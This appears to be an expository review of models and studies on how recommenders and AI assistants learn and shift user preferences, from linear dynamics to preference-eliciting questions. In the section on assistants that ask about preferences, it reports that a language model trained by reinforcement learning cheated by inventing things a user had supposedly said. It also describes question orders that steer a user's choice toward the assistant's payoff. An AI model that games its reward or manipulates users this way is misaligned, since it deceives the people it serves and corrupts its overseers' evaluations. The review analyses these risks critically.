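This model makes high ratings easy to get. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total amount by which ratings fall short of the best possible. Starting from 30 degrees with η = 0.1, a service that plays the same item forever has a total regret of only about 0.85, less than it would have from playing a single completely neutral item. The service only has to find out whether the listener initially leans toward the item or away from it. The paper's algorithm tries one of two opposed items several times, adds up the noisy ratings, and switches to the other if the total is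 negative. A service can therefore get nearly perfect ratings while knowing almost nothing about what the listener liked at the start.

If everyone repeatedly receives the same item, people split into two opposed groups. Under personalisation, where each person repeatedly receives the available item closest to their taste, people instead gather around the items, and differences among those near each item disappear. The paper calls this mode collapse. It also constructs random mixtures of items that keep preferences nearly stationary, at least when the starting preference is known and the set of items is rich enough.

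Preferences in this model do not change between recommendations. The paper leaves changes that happen without recommendations, and ways to estimate the dynamics from data, for future work.

### Preferences that depend on past choices

In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown model a recommender that offers a menu of a few items in each round and lets the person choose one, as many services do. Each choice updates the person's history, which is stored as the share of past choices that went to each item. An unknown function turns these shares into a score for every item, and the chance of choosing an item is its score divided by the total score of the menu. The recommender observes the choice and a reward, such as advertising revenue.

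Suppose the score for each genre is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of a listener's past choices. A listener has chosen jazz five times, rock three times and folk twice, so jazz scores 0.6 and rock 0.44. Offered jazz and rock, she picks jazz with probability 0.6/1.04, or 57.7%. If she does, the share of jazz rises from 5/10 to 6/11, and the next time she is offered the same two, she would pick jazz with probability 60.3%. But if she had made 100 choices in the same proportions, one more choice of jazz would raise the probability only to 58.0%.

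All past choices have equal weight, so later choices dilute early ones without erasing them. If a listener has made 100 choices, none of them jazz, she must choose jazz 100 times in a row before it makes up 50% of her history. It then takes 200 non-jazz choices to bring that share down to 25%. To observe how she behaves with several very different histories, a recommender could need a number of rounds that grows exponentially.

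The recommender can count her choices, so it knows the record, but it doesn't know how the record affects her. An item's score can rise with its share of her past choices, as in a habit, or fall, as in boredom, and choosing one item can raise or lower the scores of others. The record includes only the items she chose, not the others on the menu. The model also doesn't represent a taste that shows in her first choice, since a person with no record gives every item the same score.

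Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can always come close to the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows the scoring function. The recommender may have to commit early to earn the best late rewards, and history changes too slowly for it to reverse that commitment once it knows what those rewards are. They therefore compare their algorithm with mixtures of choices that a recommender can produce from any history by choosing suitable menus. If every item keeps a high enough minimum score, nearly all sufficiently varied mixtures qualify. For classes of scoring function that a recommender can learn from a narrow range of histories, the algorithm's regret against these varied mixtures grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

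Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for variety, since varied menus keep people out of histories that are hard to leave. However, their variety requirement limits only what a person consumes, so a very suggestible person could satisfy it and still have her scores change a lot.

Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, treat menus as one application of a general control problem. If the controller knows the dynamics, their algorithm's regret against the best fixed state grows as √T over T rounds. Their main condition is that from any state the controller can hold the state still or move it to any nearby state, although the reachable distance may shrink near the boundary. A recommender that meets this condition could keep a listener's habits as they are, but it could also change them greatly through many small steps. A real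 service would first have to learn the dynamics, which here means how the listener responds to influence. The paper also gives a method for some unknown dynamics, but it needs an initial action that approximately holds the state still.

### Exploration and where preferences settle

A recommender that is still learning has to balance recommending the item with the highest predicted rating, called exploitation in bandit algorithms, against trying other items, called exploration. When preferences are fixed, this balance affects how fast the recommender learns and how much enjoyment the user misses in the meantime. Lankireddy and colleagues show that the balance can also affect what the user ends up liking.

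Their recommender assumes that preferences are fixed and weights all past ratings equally when estimating them. It recommends each item with probability proportional to exp(s × predicted rating). (They call this parameter a, but this report uses s to avoid confusion with persistence.) At s = 0, all items are equally likely. If there are only two items, with predicted ratings of 0.5 and 0, the first gets 73% of the recommendations at s = 2 and more than 99% at s = 10.

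Each recommendation moves the user's preference a fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not she likes it. The fraction shrinks as 1/t, on the assumption that early experiences shape tastes most.

In a simple case, the service has only two items, at +1 and −1. A listener's preference y can settle only where it equals the average of the items the service recommends at that point, which gives the equation y = tanh(s y). For s up to 1, the only solution is y = 0, so every listener ends up indifferent, whatever she liked at first. At s = 2, two more solutions appear, at about 0.96 and −0.96. A listener near 0.96 receives the +1 item about 98% of the time, which keeps her there. Indifference is still a solution, but it is now unstable, since any small change in preference grows. This contradicts a theorem in the thesis that every solution is stable.

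Lankireddy and colleagues prove a general condition that guarantees a single resting point when s is small, and in this example it gives the same threshold of 1. They also simulated three items and three users with different starting preferences. All three users ended at the same point when s = 7, but at different points when s = 8. With many users, strong exploitation produces groups that each favour one item, while strong exploration makes everyone's preferences alike. Users who share a model can also influence one another, because the service uses what it learns from one person's ratings to choose items for another. People who use the service more have more influence on others.

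At the resting points in the single-user model, the service correctly estimates a user preference that it helped to create, even though it wrongly assumed that this preference was fixed. In the 20-song example, the error kept growing because every song moved the listener by the same amount. In the single-user model, the user becomes harder to move, so her preference almost stops changing and later ratings eventually outnumber the misleading early ones.

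However, a user's preference can take extremely long to settle. The ratio of the preference's speed to the estimate's doesn't change the possible resting points, and simulations with ratios of 0.01 and 10 appeared to end at the same place. But the preference's steps shrink as 1/t, so at a ratio of 0.01, halving its distance from even a fixed target would take about 10³⁰ times as many recommendations as the user had already received. The resting points may therefore be of little use for predicting such a user's preference within her lifetime.

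### How the models differ

| Model | Does influence fade if probes stop? | Do opposite probes cancel? | Do starting differences survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, a = 1 | No | Yes | Yes, if people receive the same probes |
| Linear, stable | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Biased assimilation, one item repeated | No | No, their effects add up | Only which side of the item a person started on |
| Past choices | No, but later choices dilute it | The model has no opposite items | Differences in how people respond to their history survive |
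| Pull towards every item | No | Partly | Only with enough exploitation |

In the last model, showing a listener two opposite items weakens her existing preference, even though their effects are in opposite directions. If each item moves her taste a tenth of the way towards it, a taste of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after an item at +1 and then falls to 0.395 after one at −1. A service that alternated the two to avoid influencing her would gradually make her indifferent.

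The same recommendation policy can have opposite effects in different models. Recommending items at random makes everyone alike if each item pulls people towards it. Hązła and colleagues found that, under biased assimilation, a population almost surely splits into two opposed groups when everyone receives the same random items. A service's operators therefore can't predict whether exploration will reduce or increase polarisation without knowing how users' preferences move.

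No one family of models best fits all the experimental evidence. Biased assimilation best matches the direction of the effects in the chocolate experiment, but it can't explain why readers tired of a comic genre they enjoyed, because in this model an item that someone likes only becomes more appealing. A stable linear model with a negative b would produce tiring followed by recovery. The model of past choices could also produce tiring, if scores fall as an item's share rises, but readers' interest would then recover only if they chose something else, not if they just took a break.

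None of the works that propose these models reports fitting them to human data. Sattar and colleagues used synthetic data, Lankireddy and colleagues simulated their users, and the results on biased assimilation and menus are mathematical. Lankireddy and colleagues also review other research on recommenders that learn changing preferences from real records. One version of matrix factorisation, for example, fits a linear trend to preferences over time. These methods improve recommendations but leave unclear how the recommendations affect preferences. A fitted trend can track a listener's growing taste for jazz without showing whether the service caused it.

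## How varied the probes must be to separate preference from influence

To learn whether its songs caused a listener's growing taste for jazz, a music service has to vary what it plays. If she hears the same thing every evening, her responses can be equally consistent with strong influence and no influence, however many the service collects.

Unknowns are identifiable if different values would produce different data, so enough data can determine them. Whether influence is identifiable depends on excitation, which is variation in the probes. Excitation is persistent if it continues in every direction needed to determine the unknowns.

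### A recommender that always plays the same item

Suppose each listener's taste for jazz moves 5% of the way back to her resting level every evening (a = 0.95). Ann's resting level is 1, and songs don't affect her taste. Beth's resting level is 0, but each unit of jazz raises her taste by 0.05. The service has played both of them one unit of jazz every evening for years, and both now have a taste of 1. Ann's taste stays at 1 because that is her resting level, while Beth's falls by 0.05 each evening and regains it from the jazz.

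Ann's and Beth's responses have the same average and the same noise, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two. Records from the beginning would not help, because if both had started at 0, their tastes would have risen along exactly the same curve, Ann's by itself and Beth's because of the songs.

This problem doesn't appear in the two-equation model because the model has no resting level. With a = 1 and a constant probe of size 1, the average response rises by b each evening, so the service could estimate the influence coefficient b from the slope. But this works only because, in the model, nothing except the songs can cause a steady trend.

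The service could tell Ann and Beth apart by taking breaks from playing jazz. After 20 evenings without jazz, Ann's taste for it is still 1 and Beth's has fallen to 0.36. The service records only noise during a break, but the response to the first jazz song afterwards reflects this difference. If the service used only that first response after each break, and the measurement noise had a variance of 1, it would need about ten breaks before the difference between Ann and Beth was twice the standard error.

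### Each response depends on products of probes

Breaks are one kind of variation, and a service needs to know how much variation of any kind is enough. The 2024 paper by Sattar and colleagues on learning linear dynamics answers this for the linear model. The first step is to remove the hidden preference from the equations. In the scalar model, today's taste depends on yesterday's, and yesterday's on that of the day before, so three substitutions give

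x(t) = b u(t−1) + ab u(t−2) + a²b u(t−3) + a³ x(t−3) + process noise

The response is this taste multiplied by today's probe, plus measurement noise:

y(t) = b u(t)u(t−1) + ab u(t)u(t−2) + a²b u(t)u(t−3) + a³ u(t)x(t−3) + noise

The service knows all the probes, so it knows all the products. It can estimate their fixed but unknown coefficients, b, ab and a²b, by ordinary least-squares regression. The regression treats the leftover term with x(t−3) as noise. This term shrinks as the number of substitutions grows, provided a is below 1.

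With several tastes, the product of two numbers becomes a product of two lists. If each item has p features and the service looks back L evenings, the response is

y(t) = Σ u(t)ᵀ C Aⁱ B u(t−i−1) + leftover term + noise, with i running from 0 to L−1

The matrices CB, CAB, CA²B and so on are called Markov parameters. Suppose the features are jazz, rock and folk. One entry of CB is how much a unit of folk last night changes the response to a unit of jazz tonight, and the same entry of CAB is the effect of folk from the night before last. Each matrix has p² entries, so the L matrices contain p²L unknowns. With p = 3 and L = 6, there are 54.

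Looking back six evenings is not very far, however. If a taste keeps 95% of its value from one evening to the next, 74% of any shift in it remains after six evenings. For less than 5% to remain, the service would have to look back 59 evenings, which means estimating 531 unknowns for three features.

All of these unknowns describe influence. The 2024 model does not include the listener's resting taste, m, which would add the term m u(t) to the scalar equation. Her resting taste would then multiply today's probe alone, while the influence multiplies products of today's probe with earlier ones. When u is always 1, the probe and all the products are always 1, so the regression can determine only the sum of their coefficients, as happened with Ann and Beth.

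Alternating between +1 and −1 separates the resting taste from the influence, but it can't separate the effect of last night's song from that of the song before, because those two probes always have opposite signs. Once the listener has settled into this pattern, and without process noise, the data determine only b/(1+a), not a and b separately. A listener with a = 0.95 and b = 0.1 therefore gives the same responses as one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.077. Yet if the service switched to playing jazz every evening, it would eventually shift the first listener's taste by 2 and the second's by only 0.15.

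### Random probes and the smallest eigenvalue

Random probes avoid such patterns. Sattar and colleagues assume that the service draws each probe independently of the others, with mean zero, variance 1 in every feature, and no correlation between features. They also need a limit on extreme probes, either a maximum size or a bound on the fourth moments of the products.

To measure excitation, they put each evening's products in a column vector, multiply the vector by its transpose to get a matrix, and add up these matrices over all the evenings. Each eigenvalue of the total measures how much the data vary along one combination of the unknowns. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the combination that the data determine worst, and if it is zero, the data provide no information about that combination.

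With one feature and a memory of two evenings, N evenings of alternating probes give eigenvalues of 2N and 0. The second eigenvalue is 0 because raising both effects by the same amount leaves every predicted response unchanged. Random probes of ±1 would give two eigenvalues near N.

The theorem on persistent excitation shows that, after T interactions, the smallest eigenvalue is at least (T − L)/4 with high probability, if T is large enough. The eigenvalue would be T − L if all combinations were equally represented, so random probing very likely keeps at least a quarter of the ideal variation in every direction. The proof is harder than for ordinary linear measurements because each probe appears in the products of many different evenings, so the rows of the regression are not independent.

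The error in the estimated Markov parameters then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the service needs four times as many interactions to halve it. The bound on the error also grows with the number of unknowns and with both kinds of noise. In the bound, process noise is multiplied by the size of the probes, because a response is the product of the probe and a taste that already contains that noise.

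These guarantees are for randomly chosen probes, which few services use. Sattar and colleagues also prove a bound for any fixed sequence of probes. A service could calculate the smallest eigenvalue of its own records to see how well they determine influence. But the proof assumes the noise is independent of the probes. If the service picks tonight's song because of last night's response, last night's noise has affected tonight's probe, and the bound no longer follows.

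### What the responses leave undetermined

Even perfect knowledge of the Markov parameters does not determine the matrices A, B and C. If the hidden taste were measured in units half as large, every value of x would double. The influence coefficient would also double and the effect of taste on the response would halve, without changing any response. The scalar model avoids this ambiguity by fixing the effect of taste on the response at 1, so b is measured in units of response.

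If there are several hidden tastes, we can mix them as well as rescale them. For any invertible matrix S, replacing x by Sx, A by SAS⁻¹, B by SB and C by CS⁻¹ leaves every Markov parameter unchanged. Sattar and colleagues recover the system up to such a change of coordinates with the Ho–Kalman algorithm, which arranges the Markov parameters in a large matrix and factorises it. So a service can predict how a month of folk music would change a listener's response to jazz, but it can't meaningfully say that her second hidden taste moved by 0.2, because that number depends on the choice of coordinates. A limit on displacement would have to refer to predicted responses or to coordinates fixed by another method.

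The recovery also requires that probes can move every part of the hidden state and that every part eventually affects the responses. If no recommendation can shift a person's conviction, that conviction contributes nothing to the Markov parameters, so the method can't recover it, even though it may be what matters most to her. In the model with a resting level, such a taste would show up in the coefficient of today's probe if a service added that probe to the regression.

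### Synthetic experiments and later results

Sattar and colleagues tested the regression on synthetic systems with five hidden tastes and three features, repeating each experiment 20 times. When influence faded quickly, looking back over fewer evenings gave better estimates, because the extra unknowns were nearly zero and estimating them only added error. Looking back over more evenings worked better when influence faded slowly.

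More data sometimes made the estimates worse. With a memory of 50 evenings there are 450 unknowns, and the error peaked at 500 interactions, when the regression had exactly as many equations as unknowns. It can then fit the noise perfectly, which makes the estimates very inaccurate. With a memory of 30 evenings, the peak came at 300 interactions. A service that collected one response an evening would take 16 months to reach the 500-interaction peak, and the error would fall steadily only after that.

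In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025) set every feature of every probe to +1 or −1 at random. This reduced the number of interactions required before the guarantee applies from order p⁴L³ to order p²L², ignoring logarithms. For three features and six evenings, that is a reduction by a factor of 54, though neither result gives the constants needed to calculate the number of songs. They also assumed that extreme noise is rare, so requiring higher confidence increases the error bound less. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the 2024 bound by 3.2 but raises the newer one by at most a third.

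Their simulations used very little noise. In one of them, a probe changed the hidden state by about 1 while the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. For the listener in the scalar model, the noise is ten times as large as the influence of a song. With random probes of ±1, she would have to respond about 400 times before the service could estimate b = 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. If it already knew that a = 0.95, it could combine the effects of all earlier songs into one regression variable, and about 40 responses would do. (Both figures are arithmetic from the model without process noise.)

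The 2026 tutorial by Sattar and colleagues extends the theorem to systems in which some information arrives without a probe. For three features and a memory of six evenings, this raises the number of unknowns for each kind of response from 54 to 72. The theorem still requires influence to fade. Nobody has proved that a service could learn in this way when influence never fades (a = 1), which the tutorial lists as an open problem. The distinction between a preference and an influence matters most in that case.

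Choi and colleagues estimate influence to use it. Their algorithm probes at random for a while, then commits to the sequence of probes with the highest total predicted rating. Since the hidden state starts at zero in their model, all of that predicted rating comes from tastes the service has induced. For a listener with a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, the best sequence is either jazz every evening or its opposite every evening, and each leads to an average rating of 2.

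They prove that the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). A longer random phase sacrifices more ratings at the start but makes the service's errors smaller in every later round, and the best balance between the two gives T^(2/3). *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to √T by dropping the separate random phase. Its algorithm picks whole blocks of probes that would do best under the most favourable parameters the data still allow. Neither measure of regret penalizes changing the listener.

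### What excitation costs in displacement

The influence of random probes with an average of zero cancels on average over many listeners, but each listener still moves. In the scalar model, when the probes have a variance of 1, the variance of a listener's displacement settles at b²/(1 − a²). With a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, this is 0.103, a standard deviation of 0.32. The variance reaches most of that value within a month. At any one time, roughly a third of listeners would be more than 0.32 from where they would have been without the probes, some liking jazz more and some less.

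This is much less than the displacement of 2 that comes from playing her jazz every evening, and the random songs reveal more about her susceptibility. With a = 1, though, the standard deviation after t evenings would be 0.1√t, which grows without limit.

Using smaller probes out of caution makes the influence much harder to measure. If the service halves every probe, the product of today's probe and any earlier one falls to a quarter of its size. When measurement noise dominates, the number of responses needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the square of that product, so the service needs 16 times as many. When process noise dominates, the service needs only 4 times as many, because the noise in each response is multiplied by today's probe and therefore also halves.

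| Standard deviation of the probes | Standard deviation of displacement | Responses needed, measurement noise dominant | Responses needed, process noise dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 256 | 16 |

The last two columns are relative to probes with a standard deviation of 1. The table is calculated from the scalar model with a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, and nobody has measured these ratios in people.

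At one response an evening, the service would take 13 months to collect the 400 responses it needed above. With probes half as large, it would need 6,400 responses, which would take more than 17 years. The more favourable ratio of 4 applies only when process noise is large. For this listener and probes of size 1, process noise would exceed measurement noise only if her taste varied on its own by more than about 0.31 an evening. Process noise affects the responses only through the probes, so measurement noise always dominates if the probes are small enough.

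Learning what she likes takes less probing than learning how the probes influence her. When a service knows how its probes affect her, the information about her current taste grows with the square of the probe's size, so halving the size cuts that information to a quarter. Information about influence grows with the fourth power, because a small probe both shifts her taste only slightly and measures that shift poorly.

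Pooling responses from many listeners would take less time, but it would estimate only the average influence on their preferences, which can be near zero even when most listeners' preferences are changing.

### Learning that stops by itself

In practice, a service usually plays what it predicts the listener will like rather than probing at random, and the more certain its estimate of her taste, the less its choices vary. Suppose it plays jazz on 98% of evenings, chosen at random, and the opposite on the rest, and that each song's influence lasts only until the next evening. To separate her resting taste from its own influence, the service would need about 13 times as many responses as with an even split, and if it played jazz every evening, no number of responses would be enough.

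The opposite case is a service that has stopped playing jazz. In their 2025 paper on the separation principle, Sattar and colleagues describe a controller that sets its input in proportion to its estimate of the hidden state. If the initial estimate is zero, the input is zero, and when nothing else reveals the state, the measurement contains only noise. The Kalman filter correctly ignores this measurement, so every later estimate is also zero. A service that followed this rule and started with an estimate of zero would never play jazz, even for a listener who loves it.

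An exact zero is unlikely, and Sattar and colleagues suggest that a random initial estimate may prevent the failure. The 2026 tutorial gives an example of a failure that a different starting estimate does not fix. The controller has two inputs, one that measures the state without moving it and one that moves the state without measuring it, and it is penalized for using either. A controller that treats its estimate as exact never uses the first input, because measuring has no benefit if the estimate is already exact. For an assistant, the first input would be a harmless question. Asking it takes a moment of the person's time and improves nothing immediately, so an assistant that ignored its own uncertainty would never ask.

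A controller can get stuck just by starting close to the wrong estimate, which economists call incomplete learning. In 1976, Anderson and Taylor reported simulations in which a controller that repeatedly estimated an unknown and acted on the estimate learned the truth. In 1982, Lai and Robbins constructed a case in which such a controller instead got stuck at the edge of its permitted range of actions. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) showed that incomplete learning can happen even without limits on the controller's actions.

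Their main example has the same form as the listener's response, with a taste that stays fixed whatever songs are played. The true taste is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The controller first applies an input of 1. At each later step, it estimates the taste by least squares and sets the input to the estimate minus 1, as a service might if it played jazz only to people who liked it more than some alternative. If the estimate is exactly 1, the input is zero and learning stops. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 steps.

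A few unlucky responses at the start push the estimate towards 1. The inputs then get smaller, so new responses contain too little information to correct the estimate much, and the inputs stay small. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate reaches the truth if the sum of the squared inputs grows without limit, and otherwise settles at the uninformative value. That sum is proportional to the Fisher information, so a controller can act forever and still collect only a finite amount of information.

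Natural changes in the listener's taste don't always free the service from a wrong estimate. Keskin and Zeevi also let the true value move slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, and in 20% of runs the estimate again settled at 1. While the inputs are near zero, changes in taste hardly affect the responses, so the service doesn't detect them. The estimates don't stay stuck if the true value keeps moving away from the uninformative value fast enough, or if the controller limits how much old data it uses.

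The same trap occurs in markets. The retail agent in *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) stops learning about clicks on its advertisements once it bids zero for them. McLennan and a co-author found that even a planner who values experimentation can fall into such a trap if the planner gives little enough weight to the future. So a service that stops learning has not necessarily made a mistake by its own standards. If its objective is mainly to raise this week's ratings, finding out whether a listener might like jazz may not be worth giving her a bad evening, though the listener might well disagree.

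A separate source of information would keep the service's uncertainty bounded whatever it played. Sattar and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a sufficient condition for this, which a record of the listener's unprompted searches would meet if the searches reflected her taste and did not depend on that evening's songs. The service could also vary its probes at random. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) simulated an electricity company setting prices. Prices based only on current estimates soon stopped varying and left the estimates wrong, while adding small random changes led the estimates to the true values. Unlike the price changes in that model, however, a music service's random changes would also shift the taste it was trying to measure. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, random variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 would displace the listener's taste by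 about 0.08 for as long as it continued.

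## Choosing informative questions, and adding influence to the choice

Many random probes reveal almost nothing about a listener, yet each may shift her taste. A service can learn as much from fewer probes if it first works out which would be most informative. Computer scientists call this active learning. The service keeps a belief state over what the listener might want and calculates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction, updates the belief state with Bayes' rule, and repeats the process.

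### A small example in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Its unit is the bit. If a new listener's favourite genre is equally likely to be jazz, folk, rock or techno, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers, each ruling out half the remaining genres, would identify her favourite.

The service could ask whether jazz is her favourite. With probability 1/4 she says yes, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three equally likely genres remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected entropy after her answer is 1.19 bits, down from 2 bits, so the question has an expected information gain of 0.81 bits.

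The service could instead ask whether she prefers acoustic or electric music, which separates jazz and folk from rock and techno. If her answer always matched her favourite genre, the gain would be one bit. But some jazz is electric and some rock is acoustic, so suppose her answer points to the wrong pair 10% of the time. If she says acoustic, the service puts jazz and folk at 45% each and rock and techno at 5% each. That belief has an entropy of 1.47 bits, so the gain is only 0.53 bits, and the question about jazz is better.

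The gain also equals the entropy of her answer minus the average entropy it would have if the service already knew her favourite. This is 0.81 − 0 for the question about jazz and 1 − 0.47 for the one about acoustic music. The best questions have answers that the service can't predict but the listener can give reliably.

### Robots that ask and cars that nudge

Much of this work began in robotics, where people find it hard to write down how they want a machine to move. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) repeatedly asked people which of two trajectories they preferred. Their algorithm generated each pair so that the answer would remove as much volume as possible from the space of the person's possible preferences. In driving simulations, it found the right preferences faster than methods that did not choose or generate comparisons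 this way.

Removing volume is a flawed goal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Each answer then has a probability of one half whatever the person prefers, so every hypothesis loses half its weight. This halves the volume but leaves the hypotheses' relative weights unchanged, so the robot learns nothing. Nearly identical options have a similar problem. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

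Bıyık and colleagues used information gain instead. They tested it with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people with a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Before the questions began, the researchers asked participants to rank the features of the task, to encourage consistent preferences. This makes sense when testing an algorithm that assumes a fixed preference, but the ranking was itself a question and may have given some participants a preference that they then stuck to. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis that combines comparisons with demonstrations, explicitly assumes a stationary reward function, meaning that what the person wants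 does not change.

A probe can be an action instead of a question. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), a simulated self-driving car tests whether another driver is paying attention by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. An attentive driver usually reacts, while a distracted one may not. The car chooses movements that reduce the entropy of its belief about the driver, but it also gets a reward for avoiding collisions, so it backs off if the driver seems distracted.

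Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car that probed them gave the correct state a higher probability than a car that only observed. The calculations assumed that the driver's state stayed fixed, which Sadigh and colleagues (2016) named as a limitation because probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. A nudge might also make someone look up from the phone. If the car had detected that change, the study would have counted it as an error, because it compared the car's estimate with the state the researchers had assigned.

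### Language-model assistants that ask about preferences

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, apply the same method to assistants that know nothing about a new user. A physical therapist and a patient may both ask how to treat back pain, but the therapist wants clinical detail and the patient may want simple instructions. Their system, CAPE, first learns from many complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user about five criteria, such as tone or the use of humour, and predicts the rest. If the user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE may ask next about formal definitions.

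The evaluation covered four fields, with 100 problems per field and 50 simulated users per problem. A language model scored how well the final answers suited the users. A score of 0 corresponds to an answer written without any information about the user's preferences, and 100 to one written with the user's full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
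| A language model told to ask informative questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| A language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| No questions, average preferences assumed | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averaged 80.8 across the four fields, and the trained language model averaged 68.5. But an assistant that asked nothing and assumed average preferences would get 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. The trained model did worse than that assistant would in three of the four fields. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved CAPE about one question per user. If questions can change what people want, a gain of five points may not always justify asking them.

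In a variant where the simulated users elaborated on their answers, the trained model learned to cheat by inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. A real person might also accept such claims if an assistant confidently misstated what she had told it.

Other recent systems differ in how they choose questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model several candidate preference profiles with their probabilities and asks it for one clarifying question. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the questions about films start with genre and decade and end with details such as special effects. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an assistant that weighs better personalisation against the burden of asking, because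 people dislike answering questions. That burden doesn't include influence, since the model assumes that users already know their preferences. The benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) also treats preferences as something for the assistant to discover, and its default user reveals only what the assistant asks about.

### Whether the questions change what people want

CAPE's evaluation could not have detected any change in preferences, because each simulated user had a fixed profile. Bose and colleagues say they did not test evolving preferences or try to help users form new ones.

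*Beyond expert users* (2026) studies how people form preferences. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as the neckline. Depending on their answers, some then saw example sweaters or a short explanation and had another chance to state a preference. The study counted any preference they wrote down then as formed after seeing the material. This count can't distinguish a taste the examples revealed from one they created, or show whether other examples would have led to a different answer.

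Repeated questions may also change how people want assistants to question them. A single-session study had suggested that people start to develop such preferences as they gain experience. In the later *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people used an interface of this kind for three days, in at least six sessions of 25 minutes or more. But three people are too few to estimate an effect, and there was no comparison group that didn't use the interface.

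Two other designs vary the questions themselves. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compares conversations with and without clarifying questions. Each of its six scenarios involves three decisions, and in the version with questions the assistant asks about two of them. This design could almost test influence, but the study uses the third decision to compare how people deal with mistakes in the assistant's advice on things it asked about and things it didn't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change people's answers by varying only the wording of the question, for example by asking which of two paths "reflects better decision-making" or which "has better immediate outcomes". Even a large difference between the two groups would not show that anyone's preferences had changed, because people can answer different questions differently without changing their preferences.

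People may not always have a settled preference before they are asked. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), they often construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In the scalar model, an answer that would be different tomorrow is measurement noise, but if the person goes on wanting what she happened to say, the question has shifted her preference. A randomised comparison with a follow-up some weeks later could measure this shift, but the work on language-model assistants doesn't seem to include one.

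### The order of questions

Questions can affect what a person chooses without changing her preferences. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model a question as a partition, a division of the options into non-overlapping groups. The user doesn't know what each option is worth to her, but she learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The next question divides that group further, and this continues until one option is left. The assistant doesn't know her values either, but it knows its own payoff from each option.

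Suppose a listener would value a jazz album at 10, a rock album at 7, and a folk album and a techno album at 0. If the assistant asks "jazz, or something else?", the other three albums average 2.3, so she takes the jazz. If it asks "rock, or something else?", the other three average 3.3, so with the same values she takes the rock and never discovers the album she would have liked best.

Banchio and colleagues prove that the final choice is always worth at least as much to the user as the average of all the options. Here the average is 4.25, so no series of questions could steer her to the folk or techno album. They also prove that the assistant's best strategy needs only questions of the form "this item, or something else?"

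With more than two items, whatever fixed order the assistant asks its questions in, there are some users from whom it gets almost none of the payoff it could get if it knew their values. A suitable random order guarantees it, on average, at least 1/(n − 1) of that payoff, where n is the number of items, so at least a third with four albums. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile because only randomisation can guarantee a minimum of effectiveness with every customer.

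However, this effectiveness is measured by the assistant's own goals. The optimal random order recommends profitable items more often, and it guarantees the user nothing beyond the average she would get anyway. For the listener, a better reason to randomise is that it makes the effect of the order measurable. If chance decides which listeners hear about rock first, the service can compare them with the others and see how much the order affected their choices and what they liked a month later.

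The assistant that sold the rock album steered the listener's choice with zero displacement of her preference. A penalty on displacement would therefore do little to stop an assistant from steering people, and steering would need a separate safeguard. To check that her preference hadn't moved, the assistant could show her all four albums side by side a month later, with enough of each for her to judge. If the questions only steered her, she will choose the jazz. If she now prefers the rock album, her preference has moved, as the blind-choice experiments suggest it might.

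### Subtracting influence from the score

Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtracted it from the information gain. Their robot asks the question with the highest result and stops once even the best result is negative. The same formula works if the cost is influence:

score = information gain − penalty for influence

In the example with four genres, asking about jazz gains 0.28 bits more than asking about acoustic music. If naming jazz might make the listener like it more, and the service penalizes that influence by more than 0.28 bits, it should ask about acoustic music instead.

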